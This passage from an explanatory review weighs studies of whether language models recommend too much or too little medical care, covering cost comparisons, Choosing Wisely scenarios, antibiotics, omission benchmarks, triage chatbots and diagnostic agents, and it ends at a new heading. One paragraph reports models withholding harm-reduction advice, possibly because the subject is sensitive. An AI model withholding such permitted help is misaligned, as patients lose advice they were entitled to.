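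The MTSamples notes are also old, and medicine has changed since doctors wrote them. For example, American diabetes guidelines have accepted hemoglobin A1c for diagnosing diabetes only since 2010, so a doctor working before then had less reason to order it. Because the collection is public, the models may also have been trained on some of these notes, including the doctors' plans. That should have made the models' plans more like the doctors', so it can't account for the excess.

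Most of these problems would exaggerate the gap, so the true ratio could be well below 3.2, but they probably don't explain all of it. When the researchers changed the prompt, the average cost fell by more than half, even though the notes, the missing information and the pricing method stayed the same. The models could therefore write cheaper plans from the same notes, but by default, without being told to be sparing, they wrote expensive ones.

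Aran warns of "defensive medicine at scale", and the study itself draws the same parallel. The comparison fits the pattern of orders, but the experiment did not vary who would be blamed for a mistake. It is evidence that models recommend more care than doctors do, but it does not show why.

### Questions about one test at a time

The second study took the opposite approach, testing whether six commercial models could reject unnecessary tests and treatments. Dean Ariel of Clalit, an Israeli health care organization, Guy Laban of Ben-Gurion University and colleagues published it in *Annals of Internal Medicine*. They built 225 clinical scenarios from 15 Choosing Wisely recommendations (Blizovsky, 2026, *Language models only rarely recommend unnecessary tests*). In some scenarios the patient needed no test or treatment. Parallel scenarios added details that justified one, much as a history of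 breast cancer and new weakness in one leg would justify an MRI for back pain.

Without the parallel scenarios, a model that rejected every test would get a perfect score. *Asking the chatbot whether to get tested?* (Gueta, 2026) reports that the models recommended low-value care in 5.4% of the cases where the patient should have gone without it, and wrongly advised against care in 0.6% of the cases where the patient needed it.

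Even these low error rates would produce a fair amount of overtesting. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people ask about a scan for back pain and 20 of them need it. A model with the average error rates would recommend the scan to nearly all of those 20 and to about 53 of the other 980, so only about 27% of the people it sent for a scan would need one. Doctors might do worse, but the study can't show whether they do because it compared the models with the recommendations, not with doctors' orders.

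Unneeded care was nine times as common as wrongly withheld care, so these errors also lean toward more care, as in the *NEJM AI* study. The two studies differ in how much the models lean that way. Some lean is sensible when a missed disease does far more harm than a needless test.

The models did badly on two subjects. *AI chatbots can identify unnecessary medical tests* (Swan, 2026) reports that they recommended an unneeded ECG in 28.3% of responses about low-risk patients and an unneeded ultrasound in 42.8% of responses about small thyroid nodules found by accident. If the scenarios were divided evenly among the 15 recommendations, these two subjects account for nearly nine-tenths of the unneeded care, and the average error rate on the other 13 was about 0.8%.

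Both tests are known to cause trouble later. Neck ultrasound led to the surge in thyroid cancer diagnoses in South Korea, and ECGs started the cataract patients' cascades. If ECGs led to more care as often in low-risk patients as in those cataract patients, 283 needless ECGs for every 1,000 people who asked would lead to between 14 and 31 extra tests, visits or diagnoses.

Ariel's explanation is that the models learned medicine from doctors' writing and make mistakes mainly where doctors themselves are unsure. That would explain the pattern, but it also makes the models harder to score, because a model that recommends a test specialists disagree about may be taking one side of a real dispute. A rate of 42.8% still seems hard to defend for small nodules that cause no symptoms, given what happened in Korea.

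The averages hide large differences between models. Laban warned that chatbots could give conflicting advice on identical cases, with rates of unneeded testing ranging from below 10% to 80%. The 80% figure must apply to particular subjects, because one model with that overall rate would have put the average of the six models at 13% or higher. For someone with a thyroid nodule, the choice of chatbot could therefore affect the advice more than the guidelines do.

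The scenarios also left out insistent patients, who are a common source of pressure. Ariel gives the example of someone with two weeks of stomach pain who wants a colonoscopy without a medical reason for it. The procedure involves sedation and can injure the bowel. Gueta quotes Ariel as saying that models have become much better at resisting pressure when they recognize a danger, but that people can still persuade them. If so, the 5.4% figure is probably too low for real conversations with worried patients.

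### How both results can be true

The studies differ most obviously in what they requested. One asked for a plan, which left the model to think of every test that might be worth doing. The other asked about a single test or treatment for which a written recommendation exists. The table lists the other differences.

| | Cost study in *NEJM AI* | Choosing Wisely study in *Annals* |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | Real visits, from the notes | Invented scenarios |
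| Request | Write a care plan | Advise on one test or treatment |
| Standard of comparison | The treating physician's recorded plan | A published recommendation |
| Main measure | Cost of the orders | Share of wrong answers |

Part of the explanation may be simple arithmetic. A question about one test gives the model one chance to recommend something unneeded, while an open plan gives it another chance with every test it considers. Suppose a model wrongly accepts any given unneeded test 5.4% of the time and considers 20 possible tests for each patient. If its errors are independent:

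chance of at least one unneeded test = 1 − 0.946²⁰, or about 67%

That is within the range of 45% to 79% that Aran and colleagues found among patients whose doctors had ordered no tests. A model could therefore be equally restrained in both studies and still add tests to most visits. But ECGs and thyroid ultrasounds pull the average error rate up to 5.4%. At 0.8%, which is closer to the models' error rate on the other subjects, the chance of at least one unneeded test among 20 is only about 15%. In that case, having 20 chances to add a test doesn't fully explain the added tests, and the models must also be less strict when they write a plan than when they answer a question.

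Language models may plausibly recommend more unnecessary tests when they write a plan than when they answer a question about a specific test. A question about imaging for back pain contains the words of the relevant guideline, so the model only has to recall the rule and check whether the patient fits it. A request for a plan contains no such reminder. The model then includes whatever tests seem worth doing, and almost any test might find some disease. It also faces no penalty for a longer list. The same model might include a thyroid test in its plan for a tired office worker, yet correctly explain why she didn't need it if asked about that test.

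An older result suggests that the form of the question is only part of the explanation. In 2024, researchers asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 directly whether patients in 10,000 emergency visits needed admission, a scan or antibiotics. Both models answered yes too often. They recommended the care for most of the patients who had received it, but also for many who had not. These models are now several generations old, so the result is weak evidence of how cautious current ones are.

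The emergency notes were real, as in the *NEJM AI* study, but the scenarios in *Annals* were invented. A scenario built around a Choosing Wisely item has to include the facts that the item mentions and needs few others. A real note may also mention a dizzy spell last spring and a grandmother with diabetes, and a model can treat each detail as a reason for a test. Models may avoid unnecessary tests more easily when a case has few of these extra details.

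### An experiment that could settle it

Researchers could separate these explanations by asking one model about the same patients in both forms. The model would first write an open plan from each note. It would then say, in fresh conversations so that its earlier answers had no influence, whether the patient needed each test on a fixed list. The list would include both tests the model had ordered and tests it had left out, and some of the patients would need them.

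If the model rejected tests that it had ordered earlier, the form of the request would be affecting its answers. If it approved them, the gap between the two studies would have to come from the notes or the standard of comparison. Repeating the procedure on invented scenarios would then show whether tidy cases make the model stricter. Many direct questions are already available. *Measuring Consistency Between Large Language Models’ Responses to Preventive Care Queries* (Johnson and Gaissmaier, 2026) tested 35 models with simulated user prompts based on all 142 published recommendations of the US Preventive Services Task Force, an expert panel that advises for or against screening and other preventive care.

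Doctors would also need to do both tasks from the same notes, without meeting the patients. Their plans might be longer on paper than in the clinic, where each order takes time and they can ask the patient to come back. If doctors working from notes also spent two or three times as much as the treating physicians, the *NEJM AI* study would have measured the effect of not seeing the patient more than any tendency specific to LLMs.

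The hardest part is deciding which tests the patients needed, since neither the original doctor nor a guideline is always right. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* describes a better design, used at two outpatient clinics in Nigeria. Health workers drafted a care plan for each patient and could revise it after reading an LLM's feedback. Physicians at the clinics examined and treated the same patients, and judged the plans without knowing which ones the LLM had influenced. Laboratory tests for common conditions provided a further check. A study of overtesting could use this design and ask the physicians to mark every order they thought the patient didn't need.

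The Nigerian health workers changed their prescribing for more than half of their patients after the LLM's feedback. Studies of written advice are therefore worth taking seriously, because clinicians may act on much of it.

The outcome would also matter for agents. If models are restrained only when someone asks about a particular test, the risk of overtesting may be fairly low for a chatbot that answers patients' questions but higher for an agent. An agent has to think of the tests itself and choose among them, which is closer to writing an open plan than to answering whether the office worker needs a thyroid test. However, an agent that orders one test at a time can learn from each result before it orders the next.

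### Choosing treatments for cancer and infection

In both October studies, the important decision was whether to do anything at all. Research on cancer and serious infection mostly concerns patients who will be treated, so the decision is which treatment to give. The models do less badly in this research.

Studies in cancer care usually compare models with a tumor board, a meeting at which specialists from several fields agree on a patient's treatment. *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations* reports a trial run of two small models on a hospital's own computers. Before each meeting, the models received the information doctors had submitted about the patient and an instruction to follow the German guideline first, then European and American ones. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the clinical utility of large language models for hepatocellular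 carcinoma*, generated recommendations from three models for 13,614 Koreans with newly diagnosed liver cancer and compared them with the treatments doctors had chosen. Their prompts also referred to guidelines.

These designs are not well suited to detecting overtreatment. A model that disagrees with a tumor board may be recommending more treatment or less, and an agreement rate doesn't distinguish between them. Yang and colleagues also looked at how long patients survived, which is closer to what matters. But doctors choose gentler treatments for frailer people, so differences in survival may be due to the patients rather than the advice. Prompts that refer to guidelines also leave the models less freedom than Aran and colleagues gave theirs.

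The clearest evidence that models don't always recommend more care than doctors comes from antibiotics. Antonie, Ionescu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Recommendations for Empiric Antibiotics Versus Clinician Prescribing*, studied 493 admissions to a hospital in Bucharest. Most of the patients were elderly, and nearly two-thirds had pneumonia. Doctors treating such patients usually have to choose an antibiotic before they know which bacterium is responsible. A broad-spectrum drug is the cautious choice because it kills many kinds of bacteria, but it encourages resistance and can cause a serious bowel infection. Prescribing one resembles ordering a defensive scan, except that some of the harm falls on other patients.

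Long after the patients had left, the researchers gave an OpenAI model each case, along with data on local bacterial resistance, and asked which drugs it would prescribe for the first 24 hours. They applied fixed rules to both sets of prescriptions. A regimen broke the rules if it included a drug from any of three broad-spectrum classes and the records showed no sign of severe illness or resistant bacteria.

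| | Doctors | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Regimens that broke the rules | 17.0% | 4.9% |
| Regimens with any of the broad-spectrum classes | 58.6% | 39.6% |
| Total cost of antibiotics in the first 24 hours | €4,689 | €2,592 |

In 76 admissions only the doctors broke the rules, and in 16 only the model did. The model's narrower choices do not seem to have reduced coverage. Among the 158 patients whose laboratory cultures allowed a comparison, the drugs the model chose were active against the bacterium in about 70% of cases, and the drugs the doctors chose in about 61%. Doctors take cultures from only some patients, so this group may not represent the rest.

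Antonie and colleagues say that the model agreed better with their rules, but they don't claim that it would have treated patients better. A doctor may have had a good reason for choosing a broad-spectrum drug that wasn't recorded, such as how ill the patient looked. Doctors also know that an ineffective first antibiotic can kill someone with a severe infection, whereas the model's choices carried no such risk because nobody took the drugs. The model recommended narrower treatment but not less of it, since the total amount of antibiotic was similar in both groups.

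The selection of patients also limits the comparison. All 493 patients had received antibiotics from a doctor within a day of admission, because the researchers excluded 262 people who had not. The study could therefore show whether a model withheld antibiotics, which happened in five cases, but not whether it would prescribe them to people whose doctors had decided against it. This limitation matters because the models in the *NEJM AI* study added so many tests for patients whose doctors had chosen to do nothing.

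## Do language models also leave out care that patients need?

A care plan can include unneeded tests and still leave out care the patient needs. The best evidence that language models leave out needed care comes from *First, do NOHARM* (2025), which introduced a benchmark built from real questions that primary care doctors sent to specialists. The latest version extends the benchmark and covers 20 general-purpose LLMs and four medical AI tools, including newer models. Following a system's advice directly could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. More than 80% of the severe errors were errors of omission, in which the system left out care the patient needed. The rest were errors of commission, in which it recommended something harmful.

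### How NOHARM scores advice

The cases come from Stanford Health Care, where primary care doctors can ask specialists for written advice. The NOHARM researchers chose 100 of these consultations, ten from each of ten specialties. They asked eight LLMs for good and bad ways to handle each case and merged the duplicates, which left 4,249 options, or about 42 per case. An option might be to order a blood count, start a drug or send the patient to an emergency department.

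Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, then independently rated each option, for a total of 12,747 ratings. They judged whether its expected benefit outweighed its expected harm, and options that fell in between count as uncertain. They also judged how badly the patient could suffer if the doctor carried out a bad option or left out a good one. An error counts as severe only if all three called it severe.

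The first version of the benchmark turned these ratings into three scores. Suppose a model recommends five appropriate actions and three uncertain ones but leaves out a test whose absence could cause severe harm.

| Score | How the researchers compute it | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 1 − (total weight of harmful errors, up to 25) ÷ 25, averaged over cases | 0 |
| Completeness | Share of cases in which the model recommends every action whose omission could cause moderate or worse harm | The case fails |
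| Restraint | Appropriate actions ÷ (appropriate + uncertain actions) | 5 ÷ 8 = 62.5% |

A mild error has a weight of 1, a moderate error 5 and a severe error 25, so one severe error reduces the safety score for that case to zero. Restraint measures only how much a model pads its advice with actions that experts neither clearly support nor clearly oppose. It excludes harmful recommendations, which the safety score already covers.

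The latest version replaces these scores with precision and recall, weighted by severity. Precision is the share of a system's recommendations that were appropriate, and recall is the share of appropriate care that it recommended. The systems scored lower on recall than on precision. The findings on restraint come from the first version, so they apply to models about a year old, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

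### More restraint is not always safer

Across 176 models and combinations of models, safety rose with restraint up to a point and then fell. OpenAI's o3-mini had the highest restraint, at 70.1%, but OpenAI's models as a group were less safe and less complete than the others. The NOHARM researchers also tried different prompts, including one that told models to make no more than five recommendations unless more were necessary. Reducing restraint improved safety for GPT-5, which had started out fairly restrained, but worsened it for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had not. An instruction to recommend less could therefore help or harm patients, depending on how restrained the model already is.

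Even o3-mini's score means that about three in ten of its recommendations, not counting harmful ones, were uncertain. So the same models padded their advice and left out things that mattered. An invented case shows how both can happen. A doctor asks about a dizzy 75-year-old man who has low sodium in his blood and started a water pill a month ago. The most important step is to stop the pill, which probably caused the problem. A model might suggest a thyroid test, a cortisol test, a kidney panel and a chest scan without mentioning the pill. Those tests suit almost anyone with low sodium, so the model can list them without working out what caused it in this man. To recommend stopping the pill, the model has to connect the low sodium to the new pill. If it misses that connection, any further suggestions will probably be more generic tests.

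The benchmark did not test this explanation, but two of its results are consistent with it. The number of actions a model recommended did not correlate with the number of harmful errors it made. The safest models also differed from the others mainly in making fewer severe omissions of tests and of advice to patients. They seem to have chosen actions better rather than simply recommending more of them.

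### How far to trust the omission figure

The 80% figure applies only to severe errors, and overtesting is unlikely to be rated as one because raters considered medical harm to the patient and ignored cost. The NOHARM researchers say that many wasteful actions ended up in the uncertain category. An unneeded blood panel rarely causes severe harm by itself, though it occasionally starts a cascade that does. Omissions could therefore make up most of the severe errors on the benchmark even for models that overtest heavily.

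The method could also undercount omissions. The options came from eight LLMs, so the raters might never have seen an action that none of the models proposed.

Ten internists also answered 30 of the cases in the first version, using ordinary references but no AI. Their answers were less safe than the best model's and less complete than the average model's, but showed no detectable difference in restraint from the models'. That fits the idea that the cost gap in the *NEJM AI* study came partly from not seeing the patients, though ten doctors are too few to rule out a moderate difference in restraint.

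A doctor's review does not reliably fix the omissions either. The latest version includes a randomized study of 101 US generalist physicians, in which those with an AI assistant did better than those with conventional resources. But the physicians with the assistant often left out valuable recommendations it had made, and they scored lower than many AI systems alone. If they had kept those recommendations, their answers would have been better than the ones they gave and better than the assistant's.

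### Chatbots that decide how urgent a problem is

Both kinds of error also appear when chatbots perform triage. In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer tool that advises people how soon to see a clinician. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) gave the tool 60 written cases in 16 versions each. The versions varied the patient's race and sex, any barriers to care, and whether family or friends played down the symptoms. For each of the 960 prompts, the tool had to recommend staying home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, or going to an emergency department immediately.

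The tool's ratings leaned toward the middle of the scale. In cases with only one right answer, it recommended too little care for 33 of 64 emergencies (52%) and too much for 83 of 128 minor complaints (65%). For minor complaints, it mostly advised an ordinary appointment and never sent anyone to an emergency department. When patients needed to see a doctor within weeks, 93% of its answers were correct.

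The emergency figure covers only two conditions, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 misses. The tool had no misses in another 128 responses about stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta.

When Ramaswamy and colleagues described only symptoms and history, the tool overrated the urgency of 95% of minor complaints. That fell to 34% when they added findings such as laboratory results and vital signs. For a mild sore throat, it advised seeing a doctor in 81% of responses based on symptoms alone, but in none once the patient had a negative strep test and a normal white blood cell count. A chatbot like this could encourage overtesting without ordering any tests itself, because many people with minor complaints would need normal results before it told them to stay home.

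OpenAI replied that the study did not reflect how people typically use the tool, according to Pulse Today. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues examined that objection by giving the same cases to six other models (*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, 2026). How often the models missed emergencies depended heavily on how they had to answer.

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Emergencies rated too low |
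|---|---|---|
| Original | One of four letters, with the original instructions | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 35% |
| Rewritten in a patient's words | Free text | 50% |
| Rewritten in a patient's words | One of four letters | 21% |

Every free-text answer scored as a miss on the rewritten cases advised same-day care, which the scoring placed in the 24-to-48-hour category. Many answers also included conditional advice, such as going to an emergency department if blood sugar was above a certain level. A patient could check their blood sugar and reply, but the test allowed only one message. The doctor who reviewed a sample of the answers did not consider the emergency department the only defensible choice for the asthma patient, who could still speak in full sentences.

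The 52% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often chatbots miss emergencies in general. But Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health itself, and they acknowledge that the format may have changed the advice as well as its score.

Other tests find fewer missed emergencies. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) tested the chatbots on 112 invented psychiatric cases. The chatbots rated the urgency of 23 of 415 emergencies (5.5%) too low, each time advising assessment within 24 to 48 hours. They rated about 61% of the less urgent cases too high. Some of those errors may be matters of opinion, since pairs of clinicians who rated the same case agreed only 63% of the time. Each message contained every relevant fact, but a person in crisis might leave some out.

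Language models do not always lean toward urgency. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* used questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 underrated the urgency of 8% of high-risk cases, Gemini 3.5 Flash 16% and Grok 4.1 22%. The three models overrated the urgency of only 5% to 7% of all cases.

Newer models miss less overall but can still miss many cases of a particular disease. The company Cortico reports that on its own benchmark, Claude Opus 5.5 missed 12 of 640 serious cases and GPT-6 Astra missed 14. Eleven of GPT-6 Astra's misses were among the benchmark's 25 pancreatic cancer cases.

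### Vague advice on preventive care

A model can also fail a patient by not clearly saying what to do. When Johnson and Gaissmaier compared models' answers with the US Preventive Services Task Force's recommendations, the best model in 2025 agreed with 67% of them, and the best in 2026 agreed with 88%. The researchers attribute the remaining differences mainly to models avoiding definite statements. An LLM used to sort the answers classed 98% of them in 2025 and 85% in 2026 as equivocating or urging the user to seek more information.

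The models seem to have learned more than their answers convey. When Johnson and Gaissmaier asked for a grade on the panel's scale, which leaves no room for hedging, the best model matched 94% of the grades. The table shows how often the models' ordinary answers agreed with each kind of recommendation.

| The panel's position | Recommendations | Agreement in 2025 | Agreement in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
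| Recommends, substantial benefit (A) | 14 | 85% | 93% |
| Recommends, moderate benefit (B) | 40 | 73% | 84% |
| Depends on the patient (C) | 8 | 92% | 95% |
| Recommends against (D) | 22 | 62% | 83% |
| Not enough evidence (I) | 58 | 28% | 41% |

About three-quarters of the mismatches in 2026 concerned services for which the panel had found too little evidence. Those answers did not steer anyone away from care that is known to help, so the overall agreement rate makes the problem look worse than it is. In 2025 the models agreed clearly less often with advice against a service than with advice for one. That difference had nearly disappeared by 2026, but most of the models tested that year were new to the study.

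Where the evidence is good, a vague answer can lead patients to skip useful care or get care they don't need. A 70-year-old man who used to smoke may skip a useful scan for an aortic aneurysm if the chatbot only lists considerations. Someone who asks about a screening test that the panel advises against may take a similar list as permission to have it. The figures are somewhat uncertain because one LLM judged whether each answer matched. It gave consistent results when run twice, but it could have made the same mistakes both times.

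Models may also withhold more advice on some subjects than others. *IatroBench* (2026) scores the potential harm of what a model leaves out, from 0 to 4. In ten emergencies where early treatment matters most ("golden hour" scenarios), GPT-5.2 averaged 0.7 and Anthropic's Opus model 0.5. In nine scenarios about making a risky activity less dangerous (harm reduction), GPT-5.2 averaged 1.8 and Opus 0.7. GPT-5.2 may have withheld advice because the subject is sensitive, but it could also have had less information about it. Many of the scores come from a single response, so small differences mean little.

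### Measuring only one kind of error

*Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* found that six models were 89% accurate on 50 cases, half of which were emergencies. A chatbot that sent everyone to an emergency department would have scored 50% on those cases, and would score 1% if only one case in 100 were an emergency. Because it would never miss an emergency, it would get a perfect score both times on a test that counted only missed emergencies.

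A test that counted only unneeded care would have the opposite flaw, because a model could get a perfect score by recommending nothing. Recommending nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of the NOHARM cases. The number or cost of a model's recommendations is also a weak measure of caution. The model that ordered four tests for the man with low sodium would look more cautious than one that only stopped his pill, but it would leave him in more danger.

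### Which error matters more?

The NOHARM researchers think omissions deserve more attention than they get. In their tests, doing nothing carried more risk than following any of the systems, and they warn that tuning models to be more precise could make them less safe. They add that many patients struggle to see a specialist, so somewhat excessive advice may be better than none. Ramaswamy and colleagues also think it is worse in triage to rate an emergency too low than to rate a case too high, because the first error can delay life-saving treatment while the second mostly uses up appointments.

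This is a good argument for patients like those in NOHARM. Their doctors had already decided they needed a specialist's opinion, and the 37% figure confirms that many needed something done. The *NEJM AI* study included many patients whose doctors had ordered no tests. Those patients had less to lose from an omission and more to lose from a needless work-up.

Invented numbers can illustrate the effect of case mix. Suppose a chatbot misses 5% of emergencies and sends 30% of everyone else for urgent care they don't need. Suppose also that an unneeded visit does one unit of harm and a missed emergency does 100.

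| Emergencies per 1,000 users | Missed emergencies | Unneeded visits | Harm from misses | Harm from visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.25 | 299 | 25 | 299 |
| 50 | 2.5 | 285 | 250 | 285 |
| 200 | 10 | 240 | 1,000 | 240 |

For the same chatbot error rates, whether excess or omission does more harm depends on how common emergencies are among users. With 5 emergencies per 1,000 users, as might be true of a chatbot open to the public, excess does about 12 times as much harm as omission. With 200 per 1,000, as in a busy emergency department, omission does about four times as much harm as excess.

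The result also depends on how bad a missed emergency is. If a missed emergency did 1,000 times as much harm as an unneeded visit, misses would cause almost as much harm as unneeded visits even in the first group. Two people could therefore accept the same error rates and still disagree about whether to worry more about omissions or excess, because they have different patients in mind or weigh a missed emergency differently. A chatbot tuned on hospital cases and then released to the public would probably recommend too much care.

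## What do agents do when they order tests one at a time?

Agents that order tests one at a time make several kinds of mistakes, including overtesting. The evidence comes from sequential diagnosis, an evaluation in which an agent starts with a few facts about a patient, requests information step by step, and decides when to stop and name a disease. Most versions put a price on each request.

Suppose a man comes to an emergency department with chest pain caused by a blood clot in his lung. An agent orders too many tests if it finds the clot on a scan and then adds an ultrasound of his gallbladder. It orders the wrong tests if it scans his stomach and never looks at his lungs. It stops too early if it sees a normal heart tracing and blames a pulled muscle. It loops if it keeps ordering a scan after learning that no result is available. An agent can make more than one of these errors with the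 same patient, and the total bill does not show which ones it made.

### Difficult cases and large bills

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), from Microsoft AI, introduced SDBench, a benchmark built from 304 difficult cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The agent starts with only two or three sentences about a patient and can then ask questions, order tests or give a final diagnosis. A separate language model has the full case and reveals a finding only when the agent requests it. Tests are priced at what a large US health system charges, and each round of questions is charged as a $300 doctor's visit. A diagnosis counts as correct if it would lead to largely the same treatment as the true one.

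The last column of the table divides the average cost by the share of correct diagnoses.

| | Correct | Average cost per case | Cost per correct diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 20% | $2,963 | about $14,900 |
| GPT-4o | 49% | $2,745 | about $5,600 |
| o3 | 79% | $7,850 | about $10,000 |

These results are from 2025, and both models are now old. The test was also hard for the 21 physicians, because they were generalists facing cases that would often go to specialists, and they could not search the web or consult a colleague. They worked only on the 56 newest cases, while the models did all 304.

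o3 spent $5,105 more per case than GPT-4o and solved 29 more cases in every 100, or about $17,400 for each extra correct diagnosis. That could be good value for someone who is seriously ill with an unexplained disease, so o3's higher spending does not by itself prove overtesting. Microsoft's cost-aware orchestrator provides better evidence of waste, because it ran on o3 and was about as accurate as o3 alone for less than a third of the money.

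The set-up also encouraged spending. The plain prompt told models to ask for "enough questions and tests to reach a diagnosis" and did not mention cost. If the published case lacked a result, the model holding the case made up a plausible one, so an order for a specific test always returned a result. SDBench also contains no healthy patients, so an agent that tests everyone heavily never meets a person who would have been better off without the tests. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure false positives.

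### Newer models in general practice

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) used more ordinary cases in *GPAgentBench-2K*, a benchmark built from 2,428 real general practice records. They tested 16 models on 485 of the records. The agent has up to ten turns to question and examine a simulated patient, order tests, and then either diagnose and treat the problem or refer the patient to a specialist. The table shows results for five of the models.

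| Model | Correct diagnosis | Cost of tests per patient | Needed referrals missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 70% | $253 | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67% | $231 | 48% |
| GPT-5.4 | 64% | $147 | 51% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 57% | $34 | 40% |
| Qwen2.5 (72B) | 54% | $473 | 55% |

Chen and colleagues describe the orders of Qwen2.5, an older model, as "shotgun medicine". It spent more than three times as much on tests as GPT-5.4 and was right less often, so the extra tests did not make up for weaker reasoning. Kimi K2.6 had a low bill, but they attribute this partly to how often it referred patients. It failed to manage 72% of the people whom a general practitioner could have treated, and the bill leaves out whatever a specialist would have ordered for them.

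The study does not report what the original doctors' tests cost. It shows that some models test much more than others, but not whether $147 or $253 is too much to spend on testing these patients.

### The same work-up for almost everyone

*Diagnosing Before the Answer* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) looks more closely at how agents spend, using EDBench-CP, a benchmark of 9,302 real emergency visits for chest pain at a Boston hospital. The agent sees the triage notes and the patient's account, then orders examinations, heart tracings, blood tests or scans at Medicare prices. Its instructions are to rule out the deadliest causes without ordering everything, and it sees the running cost after each order. It must name a diagnosis within 20 steps.

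Ten open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, worked through 400 of the visits. The most accurate, Qwen3.8-27B, was right about half the time. It also spent the least, with a median of $105 per patient, while the other nine had medians between $326 and $425. Ordering every study in a patient's record once would cost $608 on average. Six of the ten models spent an average of $500 to $610 per patient, and all six were right less than half the time.

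Most of the models seem to have ordered much the same tests for everyone. Their typical bill was close to $341, the price of an ECG, one blood draw and a CT scan of the chest's blood vessels. Across all ten models, the median was $374 for patients with a clot in the lung and $366 for patients with muscle or bone pain. An agent can't know the cause in advance, and some people with muscle pain need a scan to rule out a clot. But Qwen3.8-27B spent $341 on the patients with clots and only $144 on those with muscle or bone pain, and it scored above the ten-model average in both groups. Many of the patients with muscle or bone pain could therefore have had a cheaper work-up without a worse diagnosis.

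Qwen3.8-27B, the cheapest model, missed 30% of the heart attacks, lung clots and other conditions that can kill quickly without treatment. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, with a median cost of $374, had the lowest miss rate at 24.5%, and the worst model missed 45%. The benchmark includes only patients whom the hospital admitted, so it leaves out those whom doctors sent home, who are the most likely to be worse off from an extra scan.

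*CDPR*, a study of cost-aware diagnosis, found that having several models discuss each step raised the cost of examinations, because the models tended to request more confirmatory tests each time they revisited the case. *VeriDx* (2026) reports a related problem in single models. When information arrives in stages, they often add too many diseases to their list of possible diagnoses and fail to shorten it after new evidence, which leaves them with more diseases to test for.

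### Why the physicians' results mean little

Four emergency physicians from Hangzhou, China, also worked through the chest-pain visits. Their median spending was $613, more than any model's, and they were correct in 37% of visits. Qwen3.8-27B spent $105 and was correct in 57% of the same visits. The physicians missed 34% of the time-critical conditions, compared with 25% for the model.

This comparison with physicians is weak. The physicians read machine translations of American records in an unfamiliar web tool and wrote their answers in Chinese, which were translated into English for grading. Only one physician saw each patient. Wu and colleagues discarded 70 of the 377 completed visits because the physician had taken fewer than two actions or finished in under 30 seconds, and 55 of those visits came from one physician. The remaining results differ greatly between the four physicians. The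 one who spent the most, a median of $941, missed 26% of the time-critical conditions, while another missed half.

American prices also make the physicians look extravagant. They work in Chinese emergency departments, where scans are cheap and quick to get, and they ordered about three per patient, compared with one for Qwen3.8-27B.

Wu and colleagues link the physicians' spending to defensive medicine. But nobody could sue these physicians over a patient from an old Boston record, so any defensive motive must have come from habit. *GraphDx* (2026) also uses "defensive medicine" to describe LLM agents that order too many tests, but attributes the behavior to uncertain reasoning. Neither study varied who would take the blame for a mistake.

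### Paying for the wrong information

One SDBench patient was in hospital for alcohol withdrawal and had drunk hand sanitizer. Used on its own, o3 suspected a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain MRI and an EEG, and gave a wrong diagnosis after spending $3,431. With Microsoft's orchestrator, the same model asked whether the patient had swallowed hand sanitizer. The patient admitted it, a blood test confirmed it, and the total cost was $795.

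After examining a number of such cases, Nori and colleagues wrote that the plain model "seemed to lack a theory of information value". It ordered tests that were reasonable for the diseases it was considering, but not the ones that would have reduced its uncertainty most per dollar. An agent like this can overtest and still miss the diagnosis, because another reasonable scan helps little if the answer depends on a question the agent hasn't asked.

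Wu and colleagues measured how well agents choose tests by scoring each model with only the opening information, with the patient's whole record, and with whatever the model had ordered for itself. Qwen3.8-27B achieved 74% of the improvement that the whole record made possible. Gemma-4-31B achieved 27%, although it spent nearly as much as ordering every study would have cost. Bad orders don't explain every failure, because in 45% of the visits that a model got badly wrong, it also failed with the whole record.

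*Evaluating LLMs for Dynamic, Multimodal Clinical Decision-Making* (Meincke, Terwiesch and Huchzermeier, 2026) provides some evidence of better choices in a simulation. The researchers connected Gemini 2.5 Pro to a virtual patient program that medical students use. The patient's condition changes while the agent thinks, and tests take time. The agent worked through four cases (pneumonia, stroke, heart failure and low blood sugar) 60 times each. As it worked, the researchers asked it for the probability of each of four possible diagnoses, using a separate channel so that the question would not affect its actions.

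In the first two steps, 59% of actions changed the probability the agent gave the true diagnosis by at least 5 percentage points, compared with 29% in steps six and seven. Meincke and colleagues see this as a sign that the agent ordered the most informative tests first and that later tests added less and less.

A good test-orderer would produce this pattern, but a mediocre one might too. Once an agent is 90% sure of a diagnosis, further evidence for it can raise the probability by at most 10 points, so the changes tend to shrink whatever the order of the tests. A stronger check would be to give the model the same results in a random order and see whether its beliefs settle more slowly.

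The agent also spent more on tests than an experienced emergency physician, averaging $660 compared with $346 in the two complex cases that the physician completed. With only one doctor and two cases, this comparison is only suggestive. Across the three complex cases, the agent carried out 22% of the recommended conversation with the patient, while the students carried out 62%. As with the hand sanitizer, it may have paid for information that it could have got by asking.

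### Stopping before the evidence is in

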